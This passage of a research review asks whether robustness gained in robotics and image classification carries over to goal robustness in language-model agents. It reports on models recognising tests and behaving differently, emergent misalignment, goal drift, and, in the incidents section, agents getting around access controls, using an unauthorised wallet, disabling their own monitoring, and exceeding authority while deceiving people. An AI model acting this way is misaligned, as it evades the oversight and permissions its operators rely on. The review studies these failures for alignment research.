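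Domain randomisation has this weakness because it maximises average reward. The alternative is to minimise the agent's regret in the level where it is highest. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the loss in training would be 1 instead of 0.001. Once the agent pursues the intended goal in those levels, its regret there falls and the adversary moves on to others.

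Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training is good enough. In their basic setting the agent observes the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level and have a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in any level, and therefore under any later mixture of levels. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but it covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

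The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward. If walls cut off the only reward in a maze, every policy scores zero and the agent can learn nothing from it. An adversary that looked for low reward could fill the training with such mazes, but one that looks for high regret would avoid them because their regret is zero.

### Three maze games

The experiments used three games in which a mouse explores a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. Ordinary levels have the cheese in the top left corner in the first game, the cheese on a dish in the second, and three keys and ten chests in the third. Distinguishing levels put the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or have ten keys and three chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and the main test used only distinguishing levels.

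With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner and key games until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. Prioritised level replay takes levels from the ordinary generator, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on the stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed versions if their regret is high. In the corner game, every version of both methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomisation failed. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

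The exact regret came from a program that solves each maze. Such a program usually doesn't exist outside simple games, so the researchers also tested an estimate, which is the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average. This worked badly in the key game, where the distinguishing levels have few chests and the agent seldom does well by chance. If the best possible score on a level is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and now averages 1, its true regret is 2 but its estimated regret is 0. The adversary then passes over a level the agent needs. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in the key game than plain domain randomisation.

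The adversary also has to be able to reach distinguishing levels. Prioritised level replay can't if the generator never produces any. ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, but only if its random changes could create them.

These results are good evidence that a better use of variety can repair a goal. They depend on someone being able to generate distinguishing levels and score them correctly, which is easy in a maze because the program itself places the cheese. It is much harder for the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example, who labels computer code but misses subtle flaws. If the adversary calculated regret from those labels, an agent that correctly reported a subtle flaw would appear to have high regret, and further training would push it towards predicting the engineer's labels instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues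 expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding distinguishing situations. That would help generate the levels, but the systems would still need correct scores.

### Rearranged demonstrations

Robots that follow instructions provide another test. In the standard LIBERO data, a robot can often infer its task from the scene alone. Earlier models did badly on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the task. Singh and Kanjilal built RageVLA by removing scene clues that reveal the task from the training data.

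Their program cuts each human demonstration into phases, such as grasping a bowl and carrying it to a shelf, and expresses the gripper's path relative to the object involved. It then moves and rotates the objects and applies the same relative path. If the gripper approached the bowl from ten centimetres above, it still does so wherever the bowl now stands. The program runs each new demonstration in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. It also moves tasks into other scenes that contain the necessary objects, changes the table surface, and uses 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This turned 6,500 human demonstrations into more than 130,000, in which object position, scene and wording no longer predict the task as they did before.

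RageVLA succeeded in an average of 55 per cent of trials on the tests that moved objects or changed the task. The published averages for six earlier models range from 0 to 11 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal themselves point out that the benchmark's flaw with instructions makes this comparison too favourable to RageVLA, so the table uses the independent rerun in which π0.5 received the new instructions.

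| Suite with changed tasks | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 22% | 20% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 53% | 51% |
| LIBERO-10 | 18% | 42% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10% | 96% |
| Average | 26% | 52% |

RageVLA's lead comes entirely from two suites. The lead is largest on LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts groceries in a basket, and RageVLA has no lead on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Singh and Kanjilal state that the model does not understand goals outside its training distribution. Rearranging the data seems to have helped it choose among familiar goals in unfamiliar layouts, but not take on new goals.

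RageVLA relied on the object positions it was given rather than simply replaying movements. When the researchers shuffled those positions but left the camera images correct, its success in the original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. But the positions come from a separate vision component that the other models lack. The researchers did not test the new data without this component, so it is unknown how much variety alone contributed.

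They also left the appearance of the objects unvaried. When LIBERO-PRO changed it on the LIBERO-10 tasks, RageVLA succeeded in 45 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for π0.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving appearance unvaried, because π0.5 had also learned from much broader data before it was trained on LIBERO. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy had a similar weakness when they randomised everything except the delay.

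### Broader alignment training for language models

Alignment training is meant to make a language model behave as its developers intend. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Seth Herd argues that developers should broaden this training to include the decisions they are most worried about, instead of hoping that good behaviour on small tasks will extend to those decisions.

In one of Herd's examples, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model works out that it could influence people to run the world in ways that nearly all of them would prefer. A program would generate many versions of such decisions, varying irrelevant details such as the setting and the length of the conversation. Herd compares this with early drone research, in which simulations with widely varied walls, lighting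 and furniture greatly improved real-world flight.

Herd also warns that such training could backfire if it contradicts the rest of a system's training. Suppose developers trained a system to seek power ruthlessly and then, as a last step, trained it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant that would never do so. If the system reasoned well, it might decide that this conclusion was mistaken.

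One reader asked what "broader" means for text. Friction values have an obvious order, but sequences of words do not, and the space of possible sequences has so many dimensions that covering even slightly more of it could take vastly more data. Herd replied that nobody knows how to describe this space, but that language models clearly represent abstract qualities such as honesty, and probably also narrower ones such as honesty when someone can tell. Training for honesty could strengthen the narrower quality, which would then be a proxy goal. The two qualities lead to different behavior only when nobody can tell whether the model is being honest, and in those situations a developer often can't score the answer.

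*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that a model's internal activity may provide a usable measure of how far a new prompt is from the training prompts. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave elsewhere too. It measures distance by comparing the model's internal activity on each new prompt, before this training, with its average activity on the training prompts. In all twelve settings tested, the misbehaviour was less likely to spread to prompts that were further away. Developers might be able to use such a distance to find gaps in alignment training, but they would first need to show that it also predicts how far good behaviour spreads.

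### Learning to recognise a test

Another reader objected that Anthropic had already tried something like Herd's proposal on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. Herd accepted this as very bad news and suggested that more varied contexts might make the training scenarios harder to recognise.

Another possible proxy goal is "behave well when the situation looks like a test," which earns full reward if every high-stakes training scenario looks artificial. To distinguish it from the intended goal, developers need temptations that the model takes to be real.

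Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) partly supports the objection. The model refused or remarked on suspicious scenarios in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic could not fully explain this but expected it to be linked to its expanded harmlessness training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to some that it was testing. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model mentioned unprompted that it was in a test in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, it performed about as well as earlier models. Training may therefore have made the model pay more attention to signs of a test without making it better at recognising tests.

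To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fiction and testing. Without suppression, the model took no misaligned actions in 100 tempting scenarios that closely resembled some of its training. Suppressing certain patterns raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, while suppressing random patterns had no such effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the scenarios without any suppression. Recognising the test could therefore account for much of the apparent improvement on these scenarios, though a fair comparison would also suppress recognition in Sonnet 4.

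The other results were more reassuring. In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate from zero to only a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Some of the improvement therefore seems real.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on training against covert misbehaviour, reports that such training reduced scheming about thirtyfold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also became more aware of their situation during the training, which makes the reduction harder to interpret.

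Training on test-like scenarios is probably not the only reason models recognise tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models Anthropic had trained on its set of such scenarios. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

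### Which kinds of variety help

Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of training data. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, the rate was 22 per cent.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
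|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the training looks quite different from the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after training on test-like scenarios, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

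Variety doesn't explain all of this improvement, and the quality of the answers evidently mattered more than the choice of scenarios. To produce the advice data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues better isolated the effect of variety in a reinforcement learning experiment. They kept the users' requests the same but added more varied background instructions and tool descriptions, none of them useful for the tasks. This is much like randomising the colour of a wall in a simulation. Misbehaviour on the tempting scenarios then fell slightly but significantly faster during training.

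A larger experiment at OpenAI found broad gains, though it doesn't show that they came from variety. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 domains. The model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than one trained on ordinary data with the same computing power, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, so one domain was enough for a good deal of transfer.

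More diverse training data helped less consistently with models that monitor other models for misbehaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that it reliably improved their detection of scheming but made little difference to, or worsened, their detection of some other kinds of failure.

Developers may also be able to resolve an ambiguity about which values training examples teach without adding examples that distinguish between them. In a small demonstration, Anthropic gave models different documents about the values they should have, then trained them on identical examples of preferences among cheeses. Each model then expressed values on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, that matched the documents it had been given. The cheese examples fit either set of values, so the documents must have determined which set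 each model learned.

For a cleaner test of variety in alignment training, researchers could train several copies of a model on the same number of equally good examples, drawn from one kind of situation for some copies and from ten or a hundred for others. They would then compare the copies on realistic tasks unlike any in training, with and without suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test. OpenAI lists test recognition among the factors that future versions of its own experiment with alignment documents should control for. If variety repairs goals as it repairs skills, copies trained on more kinds of situation should misbehave less, even when those internal signs are suppressed.

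## Whether robustness in one domain predicts robustness in language-model agents

If robustness were a general trait, models that perform well under one kind of shift would tend to perform well under others. A training method that makes robots robust would then probably help other systems too. Researchers can test whether robustness is general by evaluating many models under several shifts and checking whether the same ones do well each time. The largest such studies date from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers.

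### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, on images like those in their training data and on images from a different distribution. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, rescaled to spread out values near 0 and 100 per cent, the models usually lay almost on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on the original test images explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line.

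This means that models which are better at a task usually stay better at it after a shift. It doesn't follow that robustness to one shift predicts robustness to another, because a good model may do well under both simply by being accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had separated the two with a measure they call effective robustness,

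ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) the shifted accuracy of ordinary models that score x on the standard test. Suppose ordinary models that score 80 per cent on the standard test score 70 on the shifted one, and those that score 90 score 82. A model with scores of 80 and 75 then has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model with scores of 90 and 82 has none, although it does better on both tests.

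Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, on synthetic and natural shifts. The synthetic shifts altered existing images with corruptions such as blur, noise and artificial fog, or with tiny adversarial changes. The natural shifts included new photographs of the same kinds of object. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to the corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on one newly collected set of photographs, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

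Robustness carried over between similar shifts. Models trained against tiny adversarial changes were also more consistent across neighbouring video frames, gaining an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of videos. But they lost so much ordinary accuracy that standard models still did better on those frames.

These results contrast with domain randomisation in robotics, where artificial variation did prepare policies for the physical world. One likely reason is that artificial variation in robotics can reproduce the effects of new physical conditions, as random forces did for Valassakis and colleagues' robot arm, whereas blurring a photograph of a chair doesn't make it resemble a chair seen from behind in a cluttered room.

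Only training on larger and more diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts, as the generalisation view predicts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on the new photographs shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another network trained on 300 million images showed no improvement. These figures are for classifiers from 2020 and are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show that engineers can make a system robust to one family of shifts without making it robust in general.

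### When better scores go with worse robustness

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the straight line. In one, a model had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, to 95 per cent on images from the new one. Valassakis and colleagues' reaching policies had near-perfect scores in simulation, but their scores on the physical arm varied by a similar amount.

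*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) used the same tumour data. The researchers repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, varying the random seed and the length of training. They also used a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. For most of the networks, the versions that did better on data from the familiar hospitals did worse on data from the new one. Inverse correlations also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

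The proposed explanation is spurious features. Suppose training photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the test photographs reverse this. Relying more on the background then improves a model's training performance but worsens its test performance. In the original coin game, running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. In the photograph example, relying on the misleading feature improves the training score, so further training makes the problem worse.

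Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. This may matter for language models because their alignment training often relies on ratings from people or other models, and those ratings contain mistakes.

Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed the inverse correlations. When they kept only the models trained for ten rounds and plotted all the networks together, the pattern disappeared. The correlation between two kinds of robustness therefore depends partly on which models researchers include. Comparing only the best model from each laboratory could easily mislead.

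### New materials that were not so new

A test can also seem further from the training data than it is. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 tests that chemists would ordinarily call out-of-distribution. Each test withheld one group of materials from training, such as every compound containing a certain element or every crystal with a certain symmetry. In the main tests, the model then predicted how much energy the withheld materials absorb or release when they form.

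Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers withheld one chemical element at a time in a large database, a neural network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in energy in 85 per cent of the tests. Much simpler decision trees did so in 68 per cent. The main failures involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

Li and colleagues then checked where the withheld materials lay in the models' representations. With magnesium withheld, 76 per cent of its compounds fell in regions that the training data covered well. The network described each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so magnesium resembled elements in the training data. With oxygen withheld, 87 per cent of the compounds fell outside the covered regions. The predictions were almost useless for these compounds but good for the few inside.

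Extra data helped only in regions the training data already covered. In another database, with hydrogen compounds left out of training, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made the error on those compounds about five times larger. The extra examples strengthened patterns that didn't hold for hydrogen.

Robot results need the same check. Snow is a new material for a quadruped trained on rigid simulated ground, but the sequence of joint positions and slips that the controller receives on snow may be close to sequences from simulated slippery ground. An engineer could record both and compare the network's internal representations of them. If they overlap, the robot's success is largely interpolation and is weaker evidence of how it would handle situations that are new in every respect. Tests of language-model agents can mislead in the same way, because a familiar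 kind of request is still familiar when the company name and office are new.

Li and colleagues drew their maps in two dimensions, which can distort distances, and a material's position predicted its error only on average. But their method offers a way to assess how new a situation is for a particular model when convex hulls are uninformative.

### Copying a safe teacher

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem shared by control and language-model agents. The researchers trained learners to copy a teacher on some tasks, then measured how closely the learners matched it on others. One teacher only did the task, while the other did it safely, either by avoiding forbidden situations or by coping with disturbances.

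Their theorem concerns linear control, where the task is a matrix Q that sets the price of each deviation, and the teacher's response to a state x is K(Q)x. A learner that has seen the right K for some tasks has to guess it for others, which is easier if K changes slowly as Q changes. Under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] · Lip(K_unsafe).

Lip is the Lipschitz constant, A describes how the state evolves without control, B describes how actions affect the state, and R sets the penalty on control effort. The number α, which is at most 1, measures whether the deviations that fade most slowly are also the ones that control affects most strongly and with the least penalty.

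In a system with one state variable, x′ = ax + u plus a disturbance, and a weight of 1 on control effort, α is 1 and the factor in brackets is 1/(6a) for positive a. At a = 0.02, the safe rule is at least 8.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. At a = 0.25, the factor is 0.67, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe rule is more sensitive. For this system, the theorem doesn't apply when a exceeds about 0.26. In numerical tests, however, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

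The physics in this example is smooth, but the problem is difficult because the right behaviour changes sharply from one task to the next. The earlier bounds on simulator error don't account for this because they hold the task fixed.

Slutzky and colleagues then ran experiments with linear systems, a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to different places, and a language model that worked with customer records through a simulated web browser.

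| Learner | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller | task only | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear controller | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | task only | 0.3 | 25 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Language model | task only | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

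The errors measure the distance between the learner's output and the teacher's, in units that differ between the three kinds of learner. Within each kind, the safe teacher was only slightly harder to copy than the other teacher on the training tasks, but much harder on new ones. The effect was by far the weakest in the language model, whose error on new tasks was about one and a half times as large when it copied the safe teacher.

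This is evidence that control results have some bearing on open-ended agents, since a pattern derived in linear control also appeared in a language model. But the shared pattern is a difficulty, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent will be safe because a robot is robust.

It is also uncertain how much the experiment has to do with goals. A learner that fails to reproduce a safe teacher's behaviour may have failed to learn a more complicated rule rather than acquired a wrong goal. The language model had only about a billion parameters, and all the learners copied demonstrations instead of practising.

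### How well agents keep to a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. All the agents tested tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change goals. The researchers also found signs that agents increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier text.

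Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a fictional hedge fund, and its system prompt, a standing instruction that outranks later messages, tells it to maximise profit. Stakeholders then send messages urging it to protect the environment, and the profitable shares are never the clean ones. The score at each step is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget.

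An agent with 80 per cent of its money in the right shares has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at essentially zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps, and then a newer model took over with the whole record in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the correct goal.

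Some of this drift may be a failure of skill or understanding. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models bought the right shares with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully under the usual prompt but had trouble recovering when the prompt no longer stated that the budget included existing holdings.

The same study offers a small test of whether keeping a goal is a general trait of a model. In one experiment, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, consistent with their other results. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, despite having drifted badly after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

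Menon and colleagues also built a second environment, in which the agent sets the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted here, though neither had drifted under ordinary pressure in the trading test. But most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift more easily than they had in the trading test. Each setting had only five or ten runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

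In the hospital test, the agent was instructed to treat insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in to the pressure disobeyed its operator, but many developers would want it to. These experiments measure how consistently agents follow an instruction, and following it serves the intended goal only if the instruction expresses what the designers want.

Even so, the tests had much in common, including the models, researchers and general design, yet doing well in one did not reliably predict doing well in another. Success in a control task on an icy slope would probably not be a better predictor.

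### Whether safety training lasts

*ClawSafety* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety training for chat does not fully transfer to agents. An agent can delete a file or send a payment itself, even when the original request was innocent, whereas a chatbot can do harm only through the person who reads its answer.

The main study *ClawSafety* cites in support is *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), which trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The models kept 84 per cent of their safety gain after the helpfulness training. This was more than expected, because helpfulness training had undone much of the gain in earlier work on chat. *ClawSafety* cites the study because the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agent tasks.

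Plaut's result shows that good behaviour can survive further training, which is different from holding up in a new situation. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data and OpenAI's training on beneficial traits give more direct evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations. This carry-over is therefore real, but predicting it did not require robot experiments, and they would not have shown how large it is.

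### Incidents outside planned tests

Developers have also reported failures that nobody had set out to test for. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent researching a question downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, after getting around the controls that blocked its first attempt. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used it to pay for something its task required. In both cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was permitted or ethical, then went ahead.

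ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for this. A wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone.

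The incidents are worrying because these agents were competent in unfamiliar circumstances. They look like goal misgeneralisation, with "finish the task" as the proxy goal, but the scoring may be at fault instead. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that earlier training probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. If so, the agents learned to cheat in training and generalised that behaviour well to new circumstances.

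Researchers also can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed without trouble. The incidents rule out the strongest form of H, that agents always keep to the intended goal. Researchers would need to know whether the 44 cases came from thousands of tasks or billions to assess the weaker claim that agents nearly always do.

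### What an agent shares with a robot controller

Language-model agents work in a closed loop. They read error messages, notice when a website rejects a request, and try again. This feedback led the agent on the government website to correct its method but not its goal, which fits Bushnaq's argument that the world corrects skills more readily than values. Feedback can even carry an error forward. A stable controller shrinks earlier deviations at every step, but an agent rereads its own record, and Qwen and Gemini tended to continue the drift in theirs.

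Distance is harder to measure for an agent than for a robot. The trading test works because the fraction of money in the wrong shares is a number between 0 and 1, which an agent can in principle bring back to zero. There is no such scale for an agent that has revealed a secret or deleted the only copy of a file. Distances inside the model's representation may help identify unfamiliar requests, but they don't measure how bad an action is.

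The relevant factors are also hard to list. Menon and colleagues could vary the pressure, the length of the task and the wording of the prompt, but their results also depended on whose record the agent inherited and whether it was trading shares or putting patients in order. A developer might not have thought to vary those last two factors.

The last difference is how the system receives its objective. Peng and colleagues' arm received its target through a dedicated input, and nothing else it observed could be mistaken for a target. A language-model agent reads its goal as text, along with e-mails, web pages and its own earlier decisions, any of which can also influence what it pursues. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt changed after 15 steps to give the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude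 Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Agents therefore fully share only one of the four properties, feedback, which is not enough to keep them pursuing the right goal.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured control robustness and goal robustness across the same models or training methods. Slutzky and colleagues came closest, but they used a different learner in each domain, so their results can't show whether a method that helps in one domain also helps in the other.

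A suitable study would compare training methods, because a single trained controller can't be tested both as a robot and as a language-model agent. Researchers would apply each of many methods to a simulated robot and to a language-model agent. The methods might differ in how varied the training is and whether it targets average or worst-case loss. For the robot, researchers would measure how much its success under unfamiliar physics exceeds what its success under familiar physics predicts. For the agent, they would test whether it pursues the intended goal in situations that distinguish that goal from others it might have learned, and check separately that it has the skill to do what its designers intended.

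The analysis would have to allow for general ability, which probably improves both scores. Let x be control robustness, y goal robustness and z general ability. The correlation between x and y that remains after removing the linear effect of z is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If robustness in each of two domains correlates at 0.7 with ability, the two will correlate at 0.49 with each other even when nothing else links them. A raw correlation of 0.6 between them would fall to about 0.22 after controlling for ability.

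Researchers would need about 134 training methods for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation as weak as 0.24, the figure for corrupted and new photographs, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29. They should also include mediocre methods and unfinished training runs, because Teney and colleagues showed that a narrow selection can hide a trade-off.

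A correlation still wouldn't show that making robots robust makes agents trustworthy. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to blur was one of the better predictors of robustness to new photographs, yet training on blurred images did little to improve robustness to new photographs. A direct experiment could use a single network that both controls a robot and works as a text agent. Researchers would train some copies with randomised physics and others with fixed physics, keep the text training identical, and compare how the copies behave as text agents in situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. If the copies trained with randomised physics kept to the intended goal more often, that would be the first direct evidence about goals that supports the generalisation view. If they were only more competent at whatever they pursued, that would favour the skill view.
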